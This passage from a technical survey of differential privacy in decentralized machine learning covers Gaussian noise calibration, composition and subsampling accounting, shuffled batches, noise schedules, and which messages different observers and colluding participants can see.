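| One record's clipped gradient | add or remove | 2 | 7.46 | 9.69 |
| One record's clipped gradient | replace | 4 | 14.9 | 19.4 |
| Average over a batch of 216 | add or remove | 0.00926 | 0.0345 | 0.0449 |
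| Average over a batch of 216 | replace | 0.0185 | 0.0691 | 0.0897 |

For a single record, the noise on each coordinate is several times 2, the largest possible length of the whole gradient. The average over 216 records can also have length up to 2, but it needs only 1/216 as much noise. Adding noise of 7.46 to the sum of the clipped gradients and then dividing by 216 gives the same distribution, and the division is post-processing.

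These figures assume that the changed record is in the batch. If the agent picks its batch at random, the record may not be in it, which improves the privacy guarantee for a given σ.

### Gaussian differential privacy

Since one Gaussian release depends only on μ = Δ/σ, we can use μ itself as the measure of privacy. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define a procedure as μ-GDP if telling D from D′ by its output is at least as hard as telling a standard Gaussian from one shifted by μ, based on a single draw. Formally, an observer with false-alarm rate α must miss a true case with probability at least

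Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

The Gaussian mechanism meets this definition with μ = Δ/σ, and no smaller μ would be correct. To convert μ to (ε, δ), one uses Balle and Wang's condition. The conversion gives a whole curve of valid pairs. The noise σ = 3.73Δ, for example, satisfies all three of these:

- ε = 0.5 with δ ≈ 0.004
- ε = 1 with δ ≈ 10⁻⁵
- ε = 1.5 with δ ≈ 10⁻⁹

A single (ε, δ) pair therefore leaves out much of what we know about a Gaussian release. If an agent reaches ε = 4 with one Gaussian release at δ = 10⁻⁵, then μ is 0.925, and an observer with a 1% false-alarm rate detects a true case with probability at most about 8%, whereas the general definition allows 55%. At ε = 8 and the same δ, μ is 1.67 and the detection probability is at most about 25%.

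Dong and colleagues consider μ ≤ 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline, and μ = 3 "basically non-private", since an observer can then keep both error rates at 7%. They also show that μ grows in proportion to the number of records a person contributes. At σ = 3.73Δ, a person with one record has μ = 0.27, and a person with ten has μ = 2.7, which is close to no protection.

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) extends the measure to training algorithms that are not exactly Gaussian. It numerically computes the algorithm's trade-off curve between false alarms and misses, then finds the smallest μ that is valid for the whole curve. Bellet and colleagues use μ-GDP to analyze decentralized learning. They write the noise's standard deviation as Δσ, so their σ is the noise multiplier z, and one release is (1/σ)-GDP.

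### Why the model's size does not matter for privacy

The number of parameters d does not appear in the privacy condition, even though the agent adds noise to all d coordinates. This is because L depends on the noise only through v·ξ, the noise's component along the line from a′ to a. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so we can rotate the axes until v lies along the first one. The other d − 1 coordinates then have the same distribution under D and D′, so an observer learns nothing from them. *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (2024) states that distinguishing two d-dimensional Gaussians a distance ‖v‖ apart is exactly as hard as distinguishing two one-dimensional Gaussians the same distance apart.

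Laplace noise, the usual choice for δ = 0, lacks this symmetry. Its scale must be proportional to the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. If one record changes each of 50 counts by 1, that sum is 50. Gaussian noise scales instead with the Euclidean length of the change, which is only √50, or about 7.1. A gradient has far more than 50 coordinates, and one record can affect them all, so Gaussian noise suits it much better.

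The total noise grows with the number of parameters d, which affects accuracy but not privacy. The squared length of the noise vector averages σ²d, so its typical length is σ√d. With σ = 0.0345 from the table and a million parameters, that length is about 34.5, while the averaged gradient has length at most 2.

### The classical rule in an early decentralized method

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *LEASGD*, brought the classical rule into decentralized training. Their method divides the agents into leaders, whose models have lower losses, and followers, whose models have higher losses. It then pairs leaders with followers at random. Each agent takes a gradient step and also moves part of the way toward its partner's model. For a leader i with follower f, the update is

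new w_i = w_i − η g_i + ηρ (w_f − w_i),

where ρ sets the strength of the pull. Before this step, the agent clips g_i to norm C and adds noise with standard deviation σ₂C, where

σ₂ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

This is the classical rule with Δ = C, and Cheng and colleagues state it without a limit on ε. The pull toward the partner is post-processing.

The sensitivity constant C is correct only if the agent computes its gradient from a single record, D′ removes that record, and the agent then releases noise centered at zero. For a batch average, the sensitivity is 2C because the method clips the agent's whole gradient.

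Suppose the sensitivity Δ is in fact 2C, and an agent chooses σ₂ for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noise is then 4.84C, or 2.42Δ, and the exact condition gives ε ≈ 1.6. The classical formula would give ε = 2, but it requires more noise than necessary, and the excess offsets part of the error.

A more serious gap, separate from the formula, is that the privacy guarantee does not cover the loss values agents share. One agent periodically collects the current loss values of all the others to decide who leads and who follows. Each loss depends on private records, so sending it is a further release, but Cheng and colleagues add noise only to the gradients. In their experiments, they report ε between 4.1 and 4.7 for LEASGD over whole training runs, using a separate method to add up the privacy losses from the gradient releases.

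## Many rounds: how privacy loss adds up and multiplies the noise

A guarantee such as ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ may cover a single round of training or the whole run. The difference is large because the agent computes a new gradient from the same records in every round, and a neighbour can store all the messages and analyse them together. Composition rules bound the total privacy loss.

Suppose an agent trains for T = 200 rounds and adds enough Gaussian noise to make each round (1, 10⁻⁵)-differentially private. Every record contributes to every round, and the noise in different rounds is independent. (Noise that is correlated across rounds needs a different analysis.)

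### Basic and advanced composition

Basic composition adds up the parameters:

ε_total = Tε, δ_total = Tδ

The run then has ε = 200 and δ = 0.002. Since e²⁰⁰ is about 10⁸⁷, this bound rules out practically nothing.

Steinke shows that no better rule exists in general if δ must be zero. The proof uses Laplace noise and an output with the largest possible privacy loss in every round. This output occurs only if all T noise values are positive, which happens with probability 2^−T. A small δ lets us ignore cases this rare.

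Advanced composition does so. If the loss in one round always lies between −ε and ε, its mean is at most ε²/2 and its variance at most ε². Over T rounds the mean is at most Tε²/2 and the standard deviation at most ε√T. Allowing for a deviation of √(2 ln(1/δ′)) standard deviations gives

ε_total = Tε²/2 + ε√(2T ln(1/δ′)), δ_total = Tδ + δ′.

With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the example gives 100 + 68 = 168, which is little better than basic composition's 200. The rule helps much more when each round is very private. At ε = 0.1 per round, basic composition gives 20 and advanced composition gives 7.8. The original 2010 version of the theorem had the larger term Tε(e^ε − 1) in place of Tε²/2. In the example, that version gives 412, which is worse than basic composition.

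### The moments accountant and Rényi accounting

Basic and advanced composition use only the pair (ε, δ) for each round. Better composition rules use the whole distribution of the privacy loss L, which an agent knows when it adds Gaussian noise.

The moments accountant, which Steinke traces to a 2016 paper by Abadi and colleagues, tracks the average of e^(tL) for a range of positive numbers t. The losses of successive rounds add, so these averages multiply and their logarithms add. For any t, the run satisfies

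δ_total ≤ exp(Σ ln E[e^(tL)] − t ε_total),

where the sum runs over the rounds. The accountant reports the best value over all t.

Rényi differential privacy expresses the same calculation in different units. The cost of a round at order a = t + 1 is ln E[e^(tL)] divided by t. For Gaussian noise with noise multiplier z = σ/Δ, this cost is a/(2z²). Costs at the same order add up over the run, and a standard conversion returns to ε:

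ε_total = aT/(2z²) + ln(1/δ)/(a − 1)

We can choose the order a that gives the smallest ε. If the agent set its noise with the classical rule, z = 4.84 and the best order is about 2.6, which gives ε = 18.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

### Composition of Gaussian releases

For purely Gaussian releases, we can also compute the total exactly. Since the loss in one round is Gaussian with mean μ²/2 and variance μ² (where μ = 1/z), the sum over T rounds is Gaussian with mean Tμ²/2 and variance Tμ². A single release with parameter √T·μ has exactly this distribution, so

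μ_total = √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²) = √T·μ when all rounds are equal.

The rule also applies to training, where each gradient depends on earlier messages, because the bound on μ in each round holds whatever those messages were.

With z = 4.84, the per-round μ is 0.206 and the total μ is 2.92, which Balle and Wang's condition converts to ε = 16 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the agent uses the exact rule instead, it adds less noise in each round (z = 3.73), so the total μ is higher. Both values of z satisfy the same per-round guarantee of (1, 10⁻⁵), so a per-round (ε, δ) pair does not determine the guarantee for the whole run.

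| Rule | ε for the run, z = 4.84 | ε for the run, z = 3.73 | δ for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 200 | 200 | 0.002 |
| Advanced composition | 168 | 168 | 0.00201 |
| Rényi, standard conversion | 18.3 | 25.4 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gaussian composition | 16.1 | 22.7 | 10⁻⁵ |

At δ = 0.002, the value that basic composition gives, Gaussian composition with z = 4.84 yields an ε of about 12.

Even the best of these figures means weak privacy. At μ = 2.92, an observer who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate can detect a record with probability up to 72%. If a paper reports "ε = 1" for each round of such a run, its method protects records poorly.

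### The noise for a whole-run budget

In practice we fix the budget for the run and solve for the noise. A total of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ requires μ_total = 0.268. Each of the 200 rounds then needs

z = √200 / 0.268 = 52.8,

compared with 3.73 for a single release. In the earlier example with C = 2 and batches of 216 records, the noise on each coordinate of the average gradient rises from 0.0345 to 0.49.

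An agent that relied on basic composition would have to make every round (0.005, 5 × 10⁻⁸)-private, which requires a noise multiplier of about 720 even with the exact Gaussian rule. The gap widens as training gets longer because the noise grows at least in proportion to T under basic composition but only as √T under Gaussian composition, where four times as many rounds need twice as much noise.

Steinke's conversion also leads to a closed formula that is always sufficient:

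z = √(2T (ln(1/δ) + ε)) / ε

The formula gives 70.7 here, about a third more than necessary. It is mainly useful for showing how the noise depends on T, δ and ε.

### Why random batches need less noise

So far we have assumed that every record contributes to every round, but SGD uses random batches. Let q be the probability that a given record enters the batch. With probability 1 − q the record is absent, and the round reveals nothing about it. The observer does not know whether the record was in the batch, and this uncertainty provides some protection even when it was.

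To see how much, let D′ be D without the record, and suppose that a round is (ε, δ)-private when the record is in the batch. For any set O of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ (1 − q) Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + q (e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ).

Collecting terms gives a new guarantee for the round:

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), δ′ = qδ

This effect is called amplification by subsampling. When ε is small, ε′ is close to qε. With q = 1/45, subsampling lowers a round's ε = 1 to ε′ = 0.037, somewhat above qε = 0.022. It lowers ε = 8 only to 4.2, because e^ε is so large that even a 1-in-45 chance of exposure matters. Amplification therefore works best when each round already has a lot of noise.

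Applying this formula and then advanced composition would again discard information. Accountants instead compute the Rényi cost of the sampled Gaussian release directly. Fan and colleagues give it, for whole-number orders a ≥ 2, as

cost(a) = 1/(a − 1) · ln Σ_k (a choose k) (1 − q)^(a−k) q^k exp(k(k − 1)/(2z²)),

with k running from 0 to a. At q = 1 only the last term remains, and the cost is a/(2z²) again.

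In their CIFAR-10 experiment, each of the ten agents held 4,500 images and trained for 9,500 rounds with an expected batch size of 100, so q = 1/45. For a whole-run guarantee of ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their accountant (a numerical method that is tighter than the Rényi formula) gave z = 2.46. If the analysis ignored sampling, Gaussian composition would require z = 105. Sampling therefore reduced the required noise by a factor of 43, nearly the full factor of 1/q = 45.

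### The scaling rule and its limits

When the noise is large enough, the required noise multiplier falls almost in proportion to q:

z ∝ q √(T ln(1/δ)) / ε

This explains the remaining factors in Li and Chi's noise formula for PORTER, where each batch contains one of an agent's m records, so q = 1/m. With batches of B records, the sampling probability rises to q = B/m, but averaging over the batch divides the sensitivity by B. The batch size therefore cancels, and the noise on the average gradient still depends on C, T, m and the privacy budget.

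The scaling rule fails when q²T is small. For ε ≤ 1, Fan and colleagues give a sufficient noise level in which z² is the larger of two quantities. One is of order q²T ln(1/δ)/ε², as in the scaling rule, and the other is of order ln²(1/δ)/ε², which does not depend on the sampling rate. With their constants, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the scaling rule applies only when q²T is at least about 3.5. Their experiment has q²T = 4.7, but 200 rounds at the same sampling rate would give only 0.1.

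The sufficient noise level is cautious, and a numerical accountant gives a lower one, but multiplying the noise by q can still give too little. For those 200 rounds, multiplying 52.8 by 1/45 suggests z = 1.17, while a calculation with the Rényi formula and Steinke's tighter conversion gives about 1.6 for ε = 1. At z = 1.17, the rare rounds that include the record reveal too much about it, and reducing q makes those rounds rarer but doesn't reduce what each one reveals.

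In decentralized training, q is the chance that a record enters its own agent's batch, which is 100/4,500 in Fan and colleagues' experiment. An easy mistake is to divide by the network's 45,000 training images instead, which would make q ten times too small and lead the agents to add far too little noise. If agents hold different numbers of records but use the same batch size, those with fewer records have a larger q and need a larger noise multiplier.

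### Shuffled batches

The sampling formulas above assume Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently with probability q. Much training code instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, so every record appears exactly once per pass. Even Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled in practice and assumed Poisson sampling to simplify the analysis.

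Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, measured what this substitution can hide. They considered one pass over the data in 10,000 batches, with δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Noise multiplier | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At a noise multiplier of 0.5, processing the records in a fixed order gives ε = 10.997, so shuffling barely helps. One reason is that the changed record can be in only one batch, so the outputs of the other batches can reveal which one. Under Poisson sampling, whether a record enters one batch doesn't affect whether it enters any other.

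Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling at sufficiently large ε. But an agent that shuffles cannot simply report the privacy figure for Poisson sampling, though many implementations do, according to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024). Poisson batches vary in size and require random access to the data, which is slow for large datasets. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) found no earlier use of Poisson sampling for private training on massive datasets, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes shuffling as still preferred in many large-scale implementations.

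An agent that shuffles its data can safely fall back on assuming that shuffling adds no privacy and counting only the rounds in which a given record appears, which is once per pass. Fan and colleagues' 9,500 rounds amount to about 211 passes. With one exposure per pass, Gaussian composition gives z = √211/0.925 = 15.7 for ε = 4. This is far below 105, but more than six times the Poisson figure of 2.46.

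### Noise and thresholds that change during training

Under Gaussian composition, the agent can use different privacy parameters μ₁, …, μ_T in different rounds, as long as their squares add up to the budget. It can also change the clipping threshold between rounds. If one record can change the gradient released in round k by at most C_k, the noise scale in that round is σ_k = C_k/μ_k.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dyn-D2P*, vary both quantities. They observed that gradients shrink as training proceeds and eventually fall below a fixed threshold, so the agent keeps adding noise for large gradients that no longer occur. Their method, Dyn-D²P, lowers the threshold and raises the per-round privacy budget over K rounds:

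C_k = C₀ ρ_c^(−k/K), μ_k = μ₀ ρ_μ^(k/K)

ρ_c and ρ_μ both exceed 1, so each makes the noise fall. The rest is the basic algorithm, extended to directed graphs that change over time. Each agent also sends a scalar weight, which corrects for unequal numbers of incoming and outgoing links.

Without sampling, for example, a budget of ε = 1 over 200 rounds requires z = 52.8 if the noise is constant. If μ_k instead grows fourfold over the run and the sum of its squares stays the same, the noise multiplier has to start at 122 and can fall to 31. If the threshold also shrinks fourfold, the noise scale falls from 122C₀ to about 7.8C₀.

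With sampling, Zhu and colleagues set μ₀ so that the total matches the budget in the formula

μ_total = q √(Σ (e^(μ_k²) − 1)), with q = 1/J,

where J is the number of records an agent holds. For constant μ, this gives μ = √(ln(J²μ_total²/K + 1)).

They tested the method with 20 agents and shuffled data split evenly among them, at δ = 10⁻⁴. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

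| Dataset and method | ε = 0.3 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, constant threshold and budget | 46.4 | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-10, rising budget only | 64.1 | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-10, falling threshold only | 66.9 | 72.0 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-10, both (Dyn-D²P) | 71.9 | 75.1 | 79.9 |
| FashionMNIST, constant threshold and budget | 45.4 | 74.7 | 80.8 |
| FashionMNIST, both (Dyn-D²P) | 84.9 | 86.2 | 87.9 |

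Without privacy, accuracy was 82.2% on CIFAR-10 and 90.0% on FashionMNIST. The gains are largest at small ε, where noise lowers accuracy most. Dyn-D²P also outperformed constant noise across a wide range of ρ_c and ρ_μ. Some of the advantage may depend on how well the constant threshold was chosen, since a lower constant threshold would also have reduced the noise late in training.

The convergence theorem supports the falling threshold but not the rising budget. Its noise term is proportional to the average of μ_k² times the average of σ_k². With a constant threshold and a fixed privacy budget, constant noise minimizes this product. With a falling threshold, a rising budget makes the term larger than a constant budget does. In the fourfold example, lowering the threshold alone cuts the term to about 0.34 of its original value, but raising the budget as well brings it back to about 0.97.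 The evidence for a rising budget comes from the experiments, which measure the final model. That model depends more on the last rounds, whereas the theorem bounds the average gradient over all rounds.

The privacy accounting is a bigger concern because Zhu and colleagues state their composition formula as exact, but it is an approximation for many rounds with enough noise. In the Poisson setting of Chua and colleagues, the formula gives ε = 0.030 at a noise multiplier of 1.3, close to the numerical bound of 0.031. At a multiplier of 0.5, it gives 0.28, while the numerical bound is 1.96.

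Dyn-D²P can fall into this low-noise range. The algorithm as written draws one record per round. With 2,500 records per agent, 3,500 rounds and a target of ε = 1, the formula for constant μ allows a noise multiplier of only 0.44, and the true ε would be well above 1. A schedule that ends with even less noise may benefit most from this error, so the comparison could make Dyn-D²P look better than it is. Changing the noise over time does not depend on this formula, so an agent could use the same schedules with a numerical accountant.

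Both schedules are fixed in advance, so they reveal nothing about the data. A threshold based on the actual gradient norms would depend on private records, and the agent would also have to account for the privacy loss from releasing it.

### Does decaying the noise cost privacy?

*Topology-aware Differential Privacy for Decentralized Image Classification* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents TOP-DP, which also reduces the noise over time. It multiplies the noise by 0.9 every 1,000 rounds but keeps the clipping threshold fixed at C = 4. The privacy proof omits this decay on the grounds that it causes no additional privacy loss. Separately, TOP-DP lets agents count noise received from neighbours towards their own.

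When the clipping threshold C is fixed, sensitivity does not fall as gradients shrink during training, so their shrinking is not a reason to reduce the noise. Sensitivity covers every possible record, including one whose gradient still reaches C, so it stays the same until the agent lowers C. Reducing the noise without lowering C gives a larger μ in every later round.

If a run has ten periods of 1,000 rounds and each round in the first period has privacy parameter μ, each round in period j has parameter μ/0.9^(j−1). The average of the squares is 3.08μ², so μ_total is √3.08 ≈ 1.76 times its value under constant noise. This calculation leaves out sampling, but including it gives about the same factor when the noise is large. A run with ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ under constant noise would have ε = 1.9 at the same δ with decaying noise.

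To keep the original guarantee, the agent could start at 1.76 times the constant noise level and end at 0.68 times that level. Alternatively, it could lower C by the same factor as the noise. Then μ stays constant and the decay doesn't weaken the guarantee, but clipping bias increases.

The error does not necessarily break TOP-DP's stated guarantee, because the theorem asks for far more initial noise than necessary. It requires a noise multiplier of at least

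σ₀ = 8 √(T ln(1/δ) ln(1.25/δ)) / (εm),

where m is the number of records per agent. Guo and colleagues used 30 agents on MNIST, which gives each agent 2,000 records. For 10,000 rounds at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 4.65, and nine reductions bring it down to 1.80. Even if the noise were at 1.80 throughout, Rényi accounting with Poisson sampling at q = 1/2,000 would give an ε below 0.4 for adding or removing a record. An agent that replaced the formula with a tight accountant, but still treated the decay as free, would lose this margin and exceed its budget.

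## Who sees which messages, and how many times a record is exposed

To apply the composition rules, we need to know how many releases an observer holds, which in decentralized training depends on who the observer is. Suppose an agent sends ten gradients in one round, one to each of ten neighbours, each with its own noise. Each neighbour receives one release, but an eavesdropper who taps all ten links gets ten, all computed from the same records. The noise scale is the same in both cases, but ε is larger for the eavesdropper, so we need to specify the observer when we claim, for example, that σ = 3.73Δ gives ε = 1.

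### What each observer knows

In the trust models below, the observer knows the algorithm, the mixing matrix W, the learning rate and the starting model. Participants are honest but curious, meaning they follow the protocol but analyse whatever they see. Only the protected agent knows its noise values and its choice of batch.

Local differential privacy assumes that the observer reads every message on every link. Averaging then hides nothing, because the observer can compute an agent's averaged model from one round's messages, subtract the agent's next message and divide by η to recover exactly the clipped gradient plus its noise.

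Fan and colleagues use a similar reconstruction for PRDO, and their guarantee also covers a curious participant who knows its own data and noise. This knowledge doesn't help the participant, because the protected agent draws its noise independently. The privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of agents, because a record belongs to one agent and, once we fix the past messages, all the other agents behave identically under D and D′.

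*Privacy Amplification by Decentralization* (2020) introduced network differential privacy, which assumes that a curious agent sees only the messages it sends or receives. Encrypted links can enforce this. The agent also knows its own gradients and noise, and can subtract both from any average it receives. An agent's noise can therefore help hide a neighbour's data from third parties, but not from the agent itself.

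*Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) refined this into pairwise network differential privacy, which gives a separate bound for each ordered pair of agents. Let D and D′ differ only in agent u's data. Then f(u, v) bounds the Rényi divergence (the per-order measure of privacy loss from the previous section) between what agent v sees under D and under D′. Suppose ten agents connect only to a central hub. The hub receives agent 1's messages directly, while agent 2 learns about agent 1 only through the hub's averages, so f(1, 2) can be much smaller than f(1, hub).

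Cyffers and colleagues let all of u's data change at once. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*, define both this user-level guarantee and a record-level one, where a single record changes. They point out that random batches strengthen only the record-level guarantee, since a user's whole dataset can affect every batch.

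Secret-based local differential privacy assumes that the observer sees every message but knows only some of the noise values. *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues, 2024) has each pair of neighbours share a secret random seed, from which both can generate the same noise. For a chosen set S of secret seeds, the full transcript must satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality against an observer who knows every seed outside S. If all the other agents collude, they know every seed, and the definition becomes local differential privacy.

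| Trust model and observer | Messages seen | Noise known |
|---|---|---|
| Local | All | Possibly everything except the protected agent's private noise |
| Network or pairwise, one curious agent | Those it sends or receives | Its own |
| Network or pairwise, colluding agents | Those any member sends or receives | All members' own |
| Secret-based, outside eavesdropper | All | None |
| Secret-based, one curious agent | All | Its own, including noise from seeds it shares |
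| Secret-based, colluding agents | All | All members' own, including noise from seeds they share |

"One curious agent" therefore describes a much stronger observer in the secret-based model than in the pairwise model. The term "single-node view" is also ambiguous. Koskela and Kulkarni (2025) use it in *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning* for an outsider who reads the state of one agent in every round. By contrast, a curious agent in the pairwise model receives messages from all its neighbours and also knows its own noise.

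### One message for all neighbours

Koskela and Kulkarni also give a formula that works for any of these observers. They write everything the observer sees as one long vector, F(D) + AZ, where Z contains the independent noise values that the observer does not know, each with standard deviation σ, and the matrix A describes how the noise enters the messages. The effective sensitivity is the length of the shortest noise vector that would change the observed messages in the same way as changing the record does. Dividing it by σ gives μ. If no noise vector can produce that change, the formula gives no guarantee.

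If an agent sends the same noisy model to k neighbours, the effective sensitivity is at most Δ for any k. A record that shifts the gradient by v shifts every copy equally, and a shift of v in the single noise vector has the same effect. The bound also follows from post-processing, since anyone with one copy can make the other k − 1.

The noise scale in PRDO illustrates this. In the notation used earlier, it is

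σ = z [γ C_g + (1 − γ) C_Δ] / (γB).

This formula and the calculation of z don't use the mixing weights or the number of neighbours, so an agent on a ring needs the same noise as one on a fully connected graph.

Extra averaging steps don't add exposures for an observer of all links either. The training algorithm of Cyffers and colleagues can average several times between gradients, but this extra averaging doesn't use the data again. Each additional message may reveal more to a curious agent who sees only some of the messages, but never more than the full transcript reveals.

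Adding fresh noise to each copy of the same model would weaken privacy, because an eavesdropper could average k copies and reduce the noise by a factor of √k. The agent would have to add √k times as much noise to each copy to compensate.

### A separate message for each neighbour

When agents have very different data, some methods have them exchange cross-gradients, which each agent computes on its own data at its neighbours' models. *Cross-Gradient Aggregation for Decentralized Learning from Non-IID data* (2021) describes one such method. An agent with k neighbours computes k cross-gradients, which generally differ because the neighbours' models differ.

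*PDSL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a private version in which each agent sends its model to its neighbours. Each neighbour computes the gradient of its own loss at that model, clips it to norm C, adds fresh Gaussian noise and sends it back. The agent then combines the noisy gradients it receives with its own.

Changing one record can shift all k of an agent's cross-gradients, each by up to Δ. The agent adds separate noise to each message, so the k messages compose in the same way as T Gaussian rounds. For an observer who sees all k messages, μ = √k Δ/σ, and the agent must multiply its noise by √k to restore the guarantee for a single release. For a neighbour who sees only the message sent to it, μ = Δ/σ.

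The worst case behind the factor √k is realistic. PDSL computes all of an agent's cross-gradients from the same randomly chosen sample, so they become nearly equal as training brings the neighbours' models together. An eavesdropper can then average the k messages to remove much of the noise.

In PDSL the full exposure count is k + 1, because each agent also broadcasts an updated model and momentum vector that contain its own noisy gradient. An observer of all links can isolate that gradient by subtracting the neighbours' contributions. The weights for combining the gradients depend on the gradients' accuracy on a shared validation set, so the weights add no exposure as long as that set contains no private records.

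Yuan and colleagues justify the noise in their cross-gradient method, DPDL, partly by the risk of interception. If an interceptor can tap every link, the noise has to be enough to protect all the messages when they are seen together. Encrypting the links would stop the interceptor from reading the messages, but the neighbours who receive them still could.

If an agent uses one batch for all its cross-gradients, a record enters all k of them or none, so the privacy accounting should treat the round as one sampled release with noise multiplier z/√k. Treating it as k independently sampled releases with multiplier z would understate the privacy loss. With k = 10, z = 2.46 and a sampling rate of 1/45, the correct Rényi divergence at order 2 is about 2.3 times the figure for independent releases. An agent that draws an independent batch for each neighbour can use the lower figure.

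### A hub with ten neighbours

The table compares a hub that broadcasts one noisy model to its ten neighbours with a hub that sends them ten separately noised cross-gradients. The neighbours connect only to the hub. In both cases the hub uses σ = 3.73Δ, which gives ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a single release. The table covers the hub's direct messages in one round and leaves out sampling and the hub's own gradient in PDSL.

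| Observer | ε, one model for all | Cross-gradients seen | ε, cross-gradients | σ needed for ε = 1 with cross-gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour (pairwise model) | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.73Δ |
| Three colluding neighbours (pairwise model) | 1.0 | 3 | 1.8 | 6.5Δ |
| All ten neighbours colluding | 1.0 | 10 | 3.6 | 11.8Δ |
| Eavesdropper on every link (local model) | 1.0 | 10 | 3.6 | 11.8Δ |
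| One neighbour who also taps every link (secret-based model) | 1.0 | 10 | 3.6 | 11.8Δ |

With C = 2 and batches of 216 records, the noise on each coordinate would have to rise from 0.0345 to 0.109 under add-or-remove adjacency. If the observer can also isolate the hub's own gradient, the eleven releases give ε = 3.8.

The secret-based row assumes that the hub uses only independent noise. If the hub also shared a noise seed with each neighbour, an outside eavesdropper would know none of the ten seeds, one curious neighbour would know one, and three colluders would know three. The hidden seeds protect less than one might expect from their number, because the neighbours' messages contain the same noise with the opposite sign.

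When the hub broadcasts its model, a single neighbour can learn almost as much from it as an eavesdropper can. Both see the first message directly. In the second round, the neighbour doesn't know what the other nine neighbours sent to the hub. If the hub gives weight 1/11 to itself and to each neighbour, the noise in those nine messages adds only 9/121, or about 7%, to the variance.

For cross-gradients, the single-neighbour row is too optimistic once the hub sends its next model. In a simplified version of PDSL, agents give equal weight to everything they average. All agents start the first round from the same model, so the changed record shifts all ten of the hub's cross-gradients equally. Each neighbour averages the cross-gradient it receives with its own noisy gradient, takes a step and returns its model. The hub then averages these models with its own and sends out the result.

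A curious neighbour can subtract its own contribution and the hub's earlier broadcast, leaving a sum that contains the nine cross-gradients the hub sent to the others. The changed record can shift this sum by 9Δ. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √18 σ, or about 4.2σ, because it combines nine noise vectors from the hub and nine from the neighbours. This gives μ = 2.1Δ/σ, more than the Δ/σ from the message the hub sent directly. Everything the neighbour has received gives a combined μ of about 2.4Δ/σ, and ε is 2.6 instead of 1.

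A guarantee against one neighbour must cover everything that neighbour receives during the run, including information passed on through other agents' models. Without an analysis of all this information, an agent can safely use the noise required against an observer of every link. The theorem for PDSL guarantees (ε, δ)-privacy "in each round", but it doesn't specify the guarantee for the whole run or which observers it protects against.

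### The same noise with different gradients

An agent can't avoid the factor √k by drawing one noise vector per round and adding it to all its cross-gradients if an observer sees two of the messages. The observer can subtract g₂ + n from g₁ + n to get g₁ − g₂ with no noise.

Suppose an agent has 216 records with loss ½(x − r)², and two neighbours have models at 1.0 and 1.1. Each record's gradient is x − r, which is 0.1 larger at the second model for any r. If the agent sends sums over all its records and clipping is inactive, the two messages differ by exactly 21.6. With one fewer record, they differ by 21.5, so the observer can tell the two datasets apart no matter how large σ is.

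Koskela and Kulkarni's formula correctly gives no guarantee here. A change in the shared noise moves both messages equally, so it cannot reproduce the effect of a record that moves them by different amounts. Bellet and colleagues express the same requirement with matrices. They write the observer's knowledge as AG + BZ, where G contains the gradients and Z the noise. Their privacy theorem requires a matrix C such that A = BC, and no such C exists with two different gradients and one shared noise vector.

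An agent can safely use the same noise for every neighbour when it sends them all the same vector. If the vectors differ, it needs separate noise for each one, or correlated noise that leaves no noise-free combination of gradients.

### Collusion

In the example with shared noise, each direct message still has μ = Δ/σ when considered separately. There can be a reasonable guarantee against each of two neighbours individually, but none once they compare messages. Pairwise values therefore do not determine the privacy loss to a coalition, which needs its own analysis.

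Cyffers and colleagues extend their definition to colluders by treating them as one agent that sees everything any of them sees. Koskela and Kulkarni remove the noise that colluders know from Z, along with the matching columns of A. This leaves less noise to mask the changed record, so the effective sensitivity stays the same or rises.

On a fixed graph, the guarantee of Cyffers and colleagues is no stronger than the local one if any colluder is a neighbour of the protected agent, although tighter accounting can sometimes improve it. If agents broadcast their messages, a coalition sees all of them when every agent outside it has a neighbour inside it. In some well-connected graphs, a coalition of order log n agents can do this. On a star graph, the hub alone sees every message, so the other agents have no more privacy from it than from an eavesdropper.

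Distance still helps if all the colluders are far away. *Differentially Private Decentralized Learning with Random Walks* (2024) studies training in which a single model travels from agent to agent. An agent's privacy loss depends on how soon after its update the model first reaches a colluder. More colluders tend to shorten that time, and distance protects less in this kind of training than when agents average with their neighbours.

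Cyffers and colleagues also propose drawing a new random graph for each communication round, so that no agent stays linked to a colluder throughout the run. With 1,000 agents, ten of them colluding, and a 1.4% chance of a link between any two, a given agent has a colluding neighbour in about 13% of rounds. On a fixed graph drawn the same way, about 13% of agents would have a colluding neighbour in every round, and the rest would never have one.

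## Per-neighbour weights: when they change the required noise and when they do not

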